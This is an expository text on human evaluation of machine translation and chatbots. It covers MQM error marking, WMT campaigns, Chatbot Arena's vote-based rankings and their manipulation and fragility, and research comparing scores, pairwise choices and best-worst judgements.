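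Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, measured how many errors annotators miss on a first pass. Professional translators marked errors in translations by 2023 systems, then reviewed a set of marks, either their own or a colleague's, without being told whose. Those reviewing their own marks kept more than 80% of them and added new ones, equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese–English and 41% for English–German. Even professionals who do this work regularly had evidently missed many errors the first time.

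The true errors are unknown, so the team used agreement between separate raters as evidence of quality. They measured how often two raters agreed on which of two translations was better, or that the two were equal. After both sets of marks had been reviewed, agreement rose from about 53% to 57% for Chinese–English and from 57% to 65% for English–German.

Reviewers in a second pass may trust marks that are wrong. To test this, the team planted false major errors in one document per language pair. Reviewers left 13% of them unchanged for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German. A few reviewers accounted for much of this, including one who kept 79%.

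Reviewing error marks made by a language model also helped. Once reviewed, these marks agreed better with the reviewed human marks than marks made from scratch did, and reviewing took 12% less time for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German. The language models had found far fewer errors than people, so the reviewers still had to do most of the searching.

Raters also mark errors more consistently when they see two translations together. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) studied errors that occurred in both translations of a segment. For Chinese–English, professionals marked the same words in both translations in 27% of cases when they saw one translation at a time and in 68% when they saw them side by side. For English–German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%.

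### Professionals and current systems

In one comparison, Song and colleagues had the same professionals judge a human English–German translation and one by GPT-4 under three procedures. The professionals significantly favoured the human translation when they marked errors in one translation at a time (p = 0.037) and when they chose the better of the two (p = 0.027). When they marked errors side by side, the difference almost disappeared (p = 0.41). More consistent marking may have removed a spurious difference, but with only 104 segments, the change could also be due to chance.

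In more recent campaigns, professionals have often ranked machine translations above human ones. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) collected the results of WMT's MQM evaluations. A human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. That year, two English–German human translations came sixth and ninth out of 19, and an English–Spanish one came eighth out of 15.

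The 2025 campaign used whole documents, original source texts and professional raters, largely as Läubli and colleagues had recommended. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. The re-tests had used the same controls to show that machines were still behind, so the 2025 result is much harder to dismiss than the 2018 claim.

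Better machines are probably the main reason, but the human translations also vary in quality. Kim and colleagues report that raters marked errors in between 19% and 87% of human-translated segments, depending on the campaign. One Chinese–English human translation already ranked 12th out of 16 in 2023. A machine that beats a commissioned translation has not necessarily beaten the best translators. In Läubli and colleagues' study, for example, the agency's second version was easier to match than its first.

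The procedure can still change the human translation's rank. In the English–Japanese study by Zouhar and colleagues, professionals placed it fifth out of ten when they saw one translation at a time, but third when they saw three or four together. Two machine systems scored higher in every arrangement. The human translation's rank may have changed because raters overlook some machine errors until they see the same passage translated correctly.

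The kind of text and the reader may also matter. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), readers preferred the human versions, and those who often used AI were no better at detecting the machine translations. Reading a story for pleasure is a different task from looking for errors, so this preference need not contradict the WMT results.

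WMT's next campaign, in 2026, is less suited to comparing human and machine translation. WMT (2026) announced that any reference translations would be machine output that people had edited or that software had selected and reviewed. Professionals can still rank the machines against each other, but without translations that people wrote from scratch, their ratings can't show whether a person would have done better.

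## Public voting on anonymous model answers

WMT hires professionals to rate texts that its organisers have chosen, whereas anyone can vote on Arena, and voters write their own prompts. They can keep chatting with two unnamed models until they have a preference, and can also vote for a tie or for "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The designers asked for a choice instead of a score because they could not expect thousands of strangers to apply the same scoring guide.

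### From votes to scores

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would favour any model that had mostly faced weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single score. If *a* and *b* are the scores of models A and B,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, so a win against a strong model counts for more than a win against a weak one. The method can also compare models that were never paired in a vote. If voters prefer A to B 60% of the time, the odds for A are 1.5 to 1. If they also prefer B to C 60% of the time, the predicted odds for A against C are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, a 69% chance of winning.

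Like Wu and Aji, Arena displays the scores on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points conventionally means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(lead / 400))

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed Gemini 4 Carbon first among text models with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. With a 7-point lead, voters should prefer the first model to the second in about 51 of 100 battles (1 / (1 + 10^−0.0175) = 0.51). They should prefer it to the tenth-place model, which is 26 points behind, in about 54 of 100.

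A single score also hides differences between tasks. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on recommending films. Its overall lead therefore depends on how often visitors ask about each topic.

### The case for public voting

Public voting has advantages over most of the methods described so far. The prompts come from people who want an answer, and each voter knows what she meant by her question, whereas a hired rater has to guess. Voters don't know which company's model wrote each answer. There is no fixed set of questions for a developer to memorise, and the prompts change as people find new uses for chatbots.

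The site also collects far more votes than a research team could pay for. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and by November 2026 the text ranking alone drew on 9.2 million votes for 427 models. Chiang and colleagues sorted the early prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest with only 1% of the prompts. However, they expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the conversations were in English, so the voters were not a sample of the general public.

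"Chatbot Arena: An Open Platform for Evaluating LLMs by Human Preference" also checks the quality of the votes. Two graduate students, whom the paper calls experts, rejudged 160 randomly selected battles in which GPT-4 Turbo faced either Llama-2-13b or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The students didn't see the models' names. They looked up facts and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

The last column of this table estimates how often each pair would have agreed by chance, based on how often each party preferred GPT-4 Turbo.

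| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Who is compared | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13b | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13b | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% |

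Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They attribute most of the gap between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked false claims. But GPT-4 Turbo won most of these battles whoever was judging, so even careless raters would often have agreed. The estimates of chance agreement are rough because they ignore ties, but they suggest that individual votes carried much less information than agreement of 72% to 83% implies. The same is true of the experts' judgements in the second match-up, where experts agreed with each other barely more often than expected by chance.

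Averages over many votes did better. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama-2-13b 81% of the time, and the experts did so 89% and 87% of the time. Both groups picked the same winner, though voters gave it a smaller lead. However, both match-ups were lopsided, so the check can't show whether voters can correctly rank two nearly equal models.

### Careless, hostile and arbitrary votes

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated how bad votes would affect the ranking. They treated about 55,000 published Arena votes as correct and replaced some with random votes to imitate voters who didn't care. With 10% random votes, one of the three models they followed rose from 39th place to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st.

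Random votes pull every model's win rate towards 50%, which narrows the gaps between models without systematically changing their order. Much of the movement in these shifts was probably chance, made worse by sparse data, since the three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes. That part should shrink as votes accumulate. Nobody has measured what share of Arena's real voters are careless.

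Hostile votes are more dangerous because they all push in the same direction. When 10% of the simulated votes went to a chosen model regardless of its answers, each of the three models tested this way rose by at least four places. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites other work in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million changed the top of the ranking. Hiding the models' names only partly prevents manipulation, because people can sometimes recognise a model from its answers. Platforms can make manipulation harder by requiring accounts, limiting how often people vote and screening for suspicious patterns.

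Chiang and colleagues tested an early version of the screening method on 25 users with obviously meaningless prompts and 25 normal users. At the stricter of two settings, it caught only 13 of the 25 users with meaningless prompts and wrongly flagged one normal user.

The third kind of vote is sincere but arbitrary. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science undergraduates to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. They judged five qualities, including reasoning and writing style, for four pairs of models. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was at most 0.27 across the 20 combinations and below zero in five. The sample is small, but the result makes it hard to defend removing voters just because they disagree with others. A careless voter and a thoughtful one with unusual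 taste can produce the same votes. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking whether a person's votes over many battles produce a sensible ranking of models, which is a better test because individual tastes partly average out.

### Removing two votes

Even when no votes are bad, the order at the top can depend on very few of them. Huang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to move one version of GPT-4 Turbo past another into first place.

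In both of those votes, the model originally ranked second had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have more influence in a Bradley-Terry model because a vote's pull on a score depends on how far the result is from the prediction. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss has a pull of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal.

Huang and colleagues' result shows that the votes had not established which of the top two models was better, but it gives no reason to think that the first and the 40th could change places. Suppose 10,000 people choose between two equally good models. By chance alone, the winner's total will typically exceed 5,000 by about 50 votes. If the count is 5,001 to 4,999, removing three of the winner's votes reverses the result. Huang and colleagues likewise looked for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking. Removing two at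 random would almost never matter.

Other datasets took more effort to overturn, as this selection from the study shows.

| Data | Who judged | Removals needed to change first place | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
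| NBA basketball | Nobody (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench, a set of 80 questions that researchers designed to separate models, was more robust than Arena because of those questions and its expert raters. The questions may well have helped, but the raters are unlikely to be the main reason, since MT-bench was also much more robust when a language model judged both. It also included only six models, so the top two were less likely to be close together. Rankings can be fragile even without raters, as in the basketball results, where the top team depended on a tiny share of the games.

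Since November 2025, Arena has shown near-ties more clearly by listing each model's "rank spread", the range of places it could occupy given the margins of error. In one snapshot, the leader had 1526 ± 10 points from 4,273 votes and the runner-up had 1522 ± 5 from 20,779, and both had a rank spread of first to third. If voters prefer one model to another 51% of the time, separating the two takes about 9,600 direct battles, which shrinks the margin of error to one percentage point.

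### Private testing and unequal sampling

More votes reduce random error, but they don't help if companies choose which results the public sees. Singh, Nan and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena under false names, then release only the one that did best. Meta had 27 such versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had entered its own models, and they disclose this.

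Picking the best score from several versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because the highest score is partly luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. But a company could still exploit that noise by keeping only the higher score.

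The size of this advantage is a more serious dispute. From simulations, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive.

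A rough calculation supports the lower figure for luck alone. With 3,000 votes on each version, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest score among 50 identical versions would be too high by an average of 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points. This error is still twice the gap between first and second place in November 2026, so it matters until enough new votes come in.

Private testing also helps companies find a version that voters really do prefer, and new votes don't remove that benefit. Arena considers this good because it helps companies identify their best models. But the version Arena's voters prefer may not be the most accurate one. Choosing between versions by vote is a mild form of training on approval, with the same risk that approval becomes weaker evidence of correctness.

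Public voting can mislead readers when the model being rated differs from the one released, as happened with Meta's Llama 4. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena, which runs the voting site, wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a customised model optimised for human preference. Arena then added the publicly available version to the site.

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies' models appeared far more often than others'. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for models from the startup Reka. Arena's founders originally proposed choosing the pairs that would reduce uncertainty most. Arena replied that it showed the best models more often to improve visitors'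 experience.

Unequal sampling doesn't by itself raise a model's score, because the Bradley-Terry calculation gives each vote less weight if its pair of models appears more often. But a model that is sampled more often gets a more precise score, and its company gets more prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues tested how much such data might help by replacing 70% of a model's training examples with examples from Arena. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. However, as Arena pointed out, a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show that scores from human voters would have risen as much.

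### Correcting for length and style

Voters may also prefer an answer because it is longer or better formatted, for reasons the discussion of validity covered. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group then running the site, introduced a correction for length and for formatting such as headings and lists. The correction changed the ranking. It works by adding a term for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

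log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + *s* × (difference in style)

The software estimates *s* and the models' scores together from all the votes. Suppose one model's answers are always longer than a rival's, by an amount that adds 0.3 to its log-odds of winning. Length alone would then give it a win rate of 1 / (1 + e^−0.3), or about 57%. If it does win 57% of its battles against that rival, the two models' corrected scores are equal.

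This correction is fair only if voters chose the longer answers because of their length. If those answers also contained more useful detail, the correction would take away credit that the model had earned. A single value of *s* also assumes that style has the same effect on every voter and every kind of request, whether for a poem or the date of a tax deadline. When Arena introduced a similar correction for positive tone, it acknowledged that its analysis was observational and that tone might be linked to an answer's quality in ways it had not measured.

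In July 2026, Arena began to measure factual accuracy directly. AI agents with search tools checked over 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and judged 87% of them true. Visitors can now switch on a ranking that weights accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' accuracy scores and their vote scores, and most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on accuracy rose.

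This is strong evidence against treating the ordinary ranking as a measure of accuracy, especially as it comes from the platform's own operators. But the accuracy score doesn't penalise a model for declining to make a claim, so an unhelpful answer can score well. The score also depends on the AI agents' verdicts being right.

### Rules and safeguards in late 2026

Arena has changed several of the practices that Singh and colleagues criticised. In September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) still gave higher-scoring models more battles. By October 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* gave public models a "typically uniform" chance of selection, though they allowed adjustments for users' experience. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

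Companies may still test several versions of a model, see the scores privately and withdraw any version they like. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit on the number of versions and for publication of every score, but Arena has adopted neither. If a company tested a model anonymously, Arena labels the model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the public release. Those later votes can correct a score that was high by chance, but not the advantage a company gains by selecting a version that suits Arena's voters.

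Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records other safeguards. Since September 2025, a filter has removed votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats with one model that the site sometimes turns into a battle between two. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. It now corrects for both biases.

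Arena selects the prompts for its Expert and occupational rankings, but its description mentions no test of the voters, even though the rankings sound as if experts had voted. The Expert ranking, launched in November 2025, uses the 5.5% of prompts that are the most specific and show the deepest reasoning. Eight occupational rankings cover fields such as medicine and law. People who write difficult medical questions probably know more medicine than most, but they may be asking because they don't know the answer. The votes would support a claim that doctors prefer a model's medical answers only if someone had checked that the voters were doctors.

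### A ranking from ordinary chats

SEAL Showdown, a rival ranking from the data company Scale AI, collects votes during conversations people are already having. According to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, users sometimes see two answers side by side and pick one, and the site then encourages them to continue with the model they picked. This gives them a practical reason to choose the answer they find more useful. Like Arena, Showdown uses a Bradley-Terry model and corrects for length and formatting. It also corrects for loading time, since people may favour the faster model. On 20 September 2025, GPT-5 Chat ranked first and Claude Opus 4.1 second.

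Arena now also turns some ordinary chats into battles, which brings the two methods closer together. Knowing who the voters are would make a larger difference. A platform that verified voters' occupations could report what nurses or programmers prefer and correct for overrepresented groups. Verification would also make it harder for one person to vote under many names. But a verified nurse can still miss a wrong dose in a fluent answer, so the platform would also have to test its voters on answers with known errors.

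## Scores, comparisons and marked errors: the form of the question

Voters use most of Arena's buttons to say which answer is better, but they use "both are bad" to say that neither is good enough. A voter can change her mind about whether the answers are good enough without changing her mind about which is better, so the form of the question affects what the votes can show.

In an absolute judgement, a rater assesses one answer against a standard and gives a verdict, such as 4 out of 5 or "acceptable". In a comparative judgement, a rater sees two or more answers together and picks the best. In best-worst choice, a rater looks at several answers, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. In error marking, as in MQM, a rater records individual faults instead of giving an overall verdict. The table applies each form to four answers, A to D, about the government grant.

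| Form | Example | What it yields | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute judgement | "A is 3 out of 5" | A level for each answer and the size of the gaps | The reasons, and a fixed meaning for "3" |
| Comparative judgement | "A is better than B" | The order of one pair | The size of the gap, and whether either answer is good enough |
| Best-worst choice | "A is best, D is worst" | The order of five pairs out of six | The order of B and C, and whether any answer is good enough |
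| Error marking | "A omits the deadline: major error" | The place, type and severity of each fault | Merits that go beyond having no faults |

In best-worst choice, a rater who picks A as the best of four outputs and D as the worst determines the order of five of the six pairs. A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D. The order of B and C remains unknown.

### Comparing and scoring under test

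*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested whether scores, which can always be turned into an order, give at least as much information as comparisons. It used seven tasks for crowd workers, five of which had known answers. Each task had 100 participants, randomly assigned either to give a number for each item or to pick the item with the larger number from each pair. The researchers then converted the numbers into choices.

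| Task | Wrong choices, comparing | Wrong choices, converted from numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of misspelled words | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

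Comparing was faster and more accurate than scoring on all five. Shah and colleagues infer that people do not compare two things by first scoring each one.

Fewer mistakes do not settle the matter, because one choice also holds less information than one number. If every rater prefers A to B, their choices show nothing about how much better A is. Shah and colleagues worked out when this loss matters. If raters give *n* scores spread evenly over *d* items, the expected squared error for each item is

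noise variance × *d* / *n*

The error from *n* comparisons shrinks at the same rate as the error from *n* scores, but it depends on the noise variance of comparisons and on an extra factor determined by how far apart the items are. Comparisons are therefore more accurate only if their noise is low enough relative to the noise in scores, and collecting more judgements does not change which method is more accurate. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches a similar rule.

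The two methods were nearly equal on the misspelling task. With five raters for each method, comparisons ordered the paragraphs better, but scores came slightly closer to the true sizes of the gaps between them, with a squared error of 0.350 against 0.358. That difference is much smaller than the variation between groups of five raters, and scoring took more than three times as long. Shah and colleagues advise researchers to try both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

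### Best-worst choice and finer scales

Best-worst choice has a good record too, though part of its advantage comes from how researchers count the raters' work. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowd workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were. Some workers rated one term at a time on a nine-point scale, and others picked the most positive and most negative of four terms. The team collected about 64,000 responses with each method. They split each method's responses into random halves and ranked the terms from each half. The two rankings correlated at 0.98 for best-worst choice and 0.95 for the scale.

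Best-worst choice reached 0.95 with 30% as many responses as the scale, but each response required a worker to read four terms. By that point, workers had read each term about 12 times for best-worst choice and 10 times for the scale, so the method reduced the number of responses but not the amount of reading. The saving could disappear with page-long chatbot answers, because reading them is most of the work, while a word takes only a moment to read.

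The advantage was much larger for some difficult items, such as positive phrases that contain a negation ("nothing wrong"), where reliability was 0.79 with best-worst choice and 0.17 with the scale. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, found a similar pattern for a task closer to rating chatbots. Best-worst choice was more reliable on both sets of news summaries, while the reliability of scores depended heavily on the dataset and the design.

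Kappa and similar agreement measures are misleading for best-worst choice. If two items are nearly equal, raters should split over which is best, and that split correctly gives the items similar scores. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017) therefore recommends checking whether two halves of the responses give similar results.

A finer scale might also make scores more reliable, because raters would not have to round when an answer falls between two points. But the extra points help only if raters can use them consistently. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad's workers rated a term twice on the nine-point scale, 37% of the second ratings differed from the first, by an average of 1.27 points. When Zouhar and colleagues' translators scored the same item twice on a scale from 0 to 100, their two scores typically differed by about 10 points, so they were not distinguishing 100 levels of quality.

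WMT has tried most of these forms. Song and colleagues report that its raters used a five-point scale in 2006, ranked five translations at a time from 2007, scored from 0 to 100 in 2016 and marked errors from 2021. They add that the 0–100 scores were reliable when each item had at least 15 judgements, far more than the usual three. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that people and automated judges agreed with each other most on a scale from 0 to 5, but its evidence is mainly about automated judges. There is no strong reason to prefer a particular number of points for human raters.

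### Standards that move

A more serious problem for scores is that raters' standards can change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for such changes in 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only votes on pairs of models that had not changed, because each model either was a dated, fixed version published by its company or had public weights.

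They model each vote using the quality the voter perceives in each of the two answers, *q*ᴀ and *q*ʙ, and the threshold *r* that an answer must reach for the voter to find it acceptable.

- If both *q*ᴀ and *q*ʙ are below *r*, the vote is "both are bad".
- Otherwise the voter prefers the better answer.

Suppose two answers have qualities of 6 and 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks the first answer. If her threshold later rises to 7, she rejects both, although she still thinks the first is better.

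The votes followed much the same pattern. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of mid-2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Voters' preferences between the two models were steadier. From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes (those for one answer or the other) had a trend of 0.00 points a month. The margin of error on that trend is about 2 points in either direction over the whole period. The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023, when it fell at one stage to 9.4 points below its starting level. Arena had few votes and few models then, so the evidence for stable comparisons comes mainly from 2024.

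Chen and colleagues then tested other explanations for the rise.

| Possible cause | Check | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Adjustment for language, difficulty, length and follow-up questions | 1.57 points |
| Harder prompts | Only easy, single-question prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
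| Changes in how companies ran the models | Only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes to Arena's page | Trend between one change to the page's code and the next | 1.03 |
| Different voters | Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Different voters | Same voter on the same pair of models | 2.30 |

The rise remained after every check, so probably no single one of these causes explains all of it. Voters who arrived later were also harsher, even on their first recorded vote, so boredom with Arena cannot be the whole reason. The check on prompts is the weakest because the records contain difficulty labels but not the prompts themselves, and people could have asked harder questions in ways the labels miss. The "same voter" is also identified only by internet address, which several people may share.

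Even if the voters did change, they may have raised their thresholds after using better models or learned to notice flaws they used to miss, and it is impossible to tell which from the votes.

### Fixed reference items

Whatever its cause, researchers can measure the drift on models that have not changed and subtract it. Chen and colleagues did this for 18 models with at least 10,000 votes each:

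1. Set aside every pair that includes the model in question.
2. Use the remaining pairs of unchanged models to estimate how much "both are bad" rose each month.
3. Subtract that rise from the votes on the model's own pairs.
4. Check whether any trend remains.

Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting worse, with an average rise of 1.40 points a month. After it, the average rise was 0.19 points. If a company sees the rejection rate for its model rise from 15% to 23% while the rate for the reference pairs rises by 7 points, only one point of the 8-point increase needs an explanation specific to that model.

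The correction removes any effect shared by all the models, including that of harder prompts, so its success does not prove that voters became stricter. Chen and colleagues point out that saved prompts with saved answers would be a more rigorous reference, because neither could change. Their data end in August 2024, so they do not show whether standards kept rising at this rate as people got used to the models of 2025 and 2026.

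Drift in absolute verdicts can also affect comparative ratings. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues calculated to identify the stronger model, each "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model. Suppose the better model wins two-thirds of decisive votes. If 64% of votes are decisive, its overall score is 61%. If voters become stricter and only 50% of votes are decisive, its score falls to 58%, even though nobody has changed their mind about which model is better.

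### When scores and choices disagree

Raters who give one answer a 5 and another a 4 would presumably choose the first when they see both. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences* with 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen crowd workers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the answers in pairs, picking the better one or calling them equal. Bansal and colleagues then converted the scores into choices.

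| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict from scores and choices | 40.6% |
| A tie under one method and a winner under the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, the two methods disagree about 60% of the time, but in most of these cases one method gave a tie and the other picked a winner. Agreement was still poor, with a kappa of only 0.11. The methods would match on about 33% of pairs by chance, given how often each produced each verdict.

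Bansal and colleagues think raters attend to different qualities when they score answers than when they compare them. To investigate, they asked some workers to explain their verdicts. In one example, the chatbot had to write a fill-in-the-blank question under a long list of rules, and both answers broke several. The workers who scored the answers mostly listed broken rules and gave the first answer a 4 and the second a 2. Two of the three who compared them preferred the second. One of the two said it was like a riddle and the first was "kind of boring". Raters plausibly check a single answer against the instructions but look for whatever separates two answers when they see both.

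The examples do not establish a general pattern, though. According to the abstract, people score denser answers higher but favour accuracy when comparing answers. But in the fill-in-the-blank example, the team reports that raters favoured the denser answer when comparing and penalised it when scoring.

A simpler explanation is that different people judged under each method, and people disagree even when they use the same one. Bansal and colleagues also compared one rater's choices with the majority of three others who had used the same method. The rater matched the majority 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a choice as half an agreement. By that rule, scores and choices matched 63.1% of the time (40.6 + 45.0/2). Changing the method therefore seems to have reduced agreement little more than changing the rater did. The method may still have had some effect, because combined verdicts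 should agree with each other more often than a single rater agrees with a majority.

In another experiment, workers saw two answers side by side and scored both. When the team converted these scores into choices between the answers, the choices differed from those implied by the original single-answer scores on 58% of pairs. Seeing a second answer may change how people judge the first, but a second round of single-answer scoring might have differed from the first round just as often. A cleaner test would have the same raters use both methods and repeat each one, so that researchers could separate the effect of the method from raters' ordinary inconsistency.

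The choice of method can still affect conclusions about models. Bansal and colleagues built two versions of a chatbot, one using an AI judge's choices and the other using its scores. When people compared each version's answers with an older OpenAI model's, the version built on choices won 45.1% of the time and the version built on scores won 39.2%. When people scored the answers instead, the version built on choices was 0.7 points behind the other. This gap is so small that a researcher who used only scores would have concluded that the two versions were about equally good.

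### Marking errors side by side

Error marking can also be comparative, as in the side-by-side procedure that Song and colleagues tested. The table shows, for each of the three procedures, how well their professional translators agreed on which of two translations was better or whether the two were equal.

| Procedure | Agreement (alpha), Chinese–English | Agreement (alpha), English–German | Ties, Chinese–English | Ties, English–German |
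|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 | 7% | 7% |
| Marking errors in two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 | 17% | 12% |
| Choosing the better of two, without marking errors | 0.24 | 0.24 | 19% | 16% |

Comparison alone barely improved agreement. The only large gain came from combining comparison with error marking for English–German, where the sample was small. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes the decision clearer, while raters who only choose have to weigh accuracy against style in their heads. All the agreement figures are low by Krippendorff's standard.

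Practice may account for some of the improvement, since the translators marked single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024. Their consistency in marking errors shared by two translations also rose when they had not seen the two together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese–English and from 46% to 64% for English–German. Song and colleagues think that side-by-side work sharpened the translators' standards, but another year of experience could have done the same.

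Asking translators simply to choose the better translation ranked systems nearly as well as asking them to mark errors, and cost about a third less by the team's estimate. All three procedures put nine of the ten pairs of systems in the same order, but the simple choices did not clearly separate the tenth. For Chinese–English, choices clearly separated two pairs of systems that single-translation marking could not, although Song and colleagues worry that simple choices miss subtle differences. Readers may have preferences that do not correspond to any particular error.

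### Hard cases for comparison

Comparison is often more reliable than scoring, but even a reliable choice between two answers may not show which model is better. When the models write very similar answers, the winner may depend on which answers the researchers happened to sample. In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) showed crowd workers five pairs of summaries of the same news article, each pair containing a new summary from each of the same two models. Workers picked the same model all five times in only 46% of cases, though someone guessing without using the tie option would do so in about 6%. They were least consistent when the two models' summaries were hard to tell apart.

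These workers may still have been reliable, since one model may have written the better summary in the first pair and the worse one in the second. Sampling more answers would solve this problem, but adding raters to a single pair would not. Ties are also hard to interpret. According to *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), ties in Arena-style voting are more common for very easy and highly objective questions. If two models both name the right capital city, they tie on that question, but this is weak evidence that they are equally good overall.

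Raters comparing two answers can also miss an error that both share. If both chatbots leave out the grant deadline, raters may all prefer the friendlier answer, even though it would not tell a citizen the deadline. Seeing two answers together helps most when only one contains the error. Song and colleagues' Chinese–English translators marked more major accuracy errors when they saw two translations side by side, including many they had missed when they saw one at a time. When both answers omit the same fact, the rater needs a checklist or a source to notice the omission.

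Choices can also form a circle. Suppose three raters judge a complete answer, a friendly one and a short one.

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete | Friendly | Short |
| 2 | Friendly | Short | Complete |
| 3 | Short | Complete | Friendly |

Two of the three raters prefer the complete answer to the friendly one, two prefer the friendly answer to the short one, and two prefer the short answer to the complete one. Each rater is consistent, but the group has no best answer. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it would rate all three equally and predict an even split in every pair, when the real split is two to one. Scores would not help much, because if each rater gave 3, 2 and 1 points, every answer would average 2, which hides the disagreement. Researchers would learn more by asking about completeness, tone and length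 separately.

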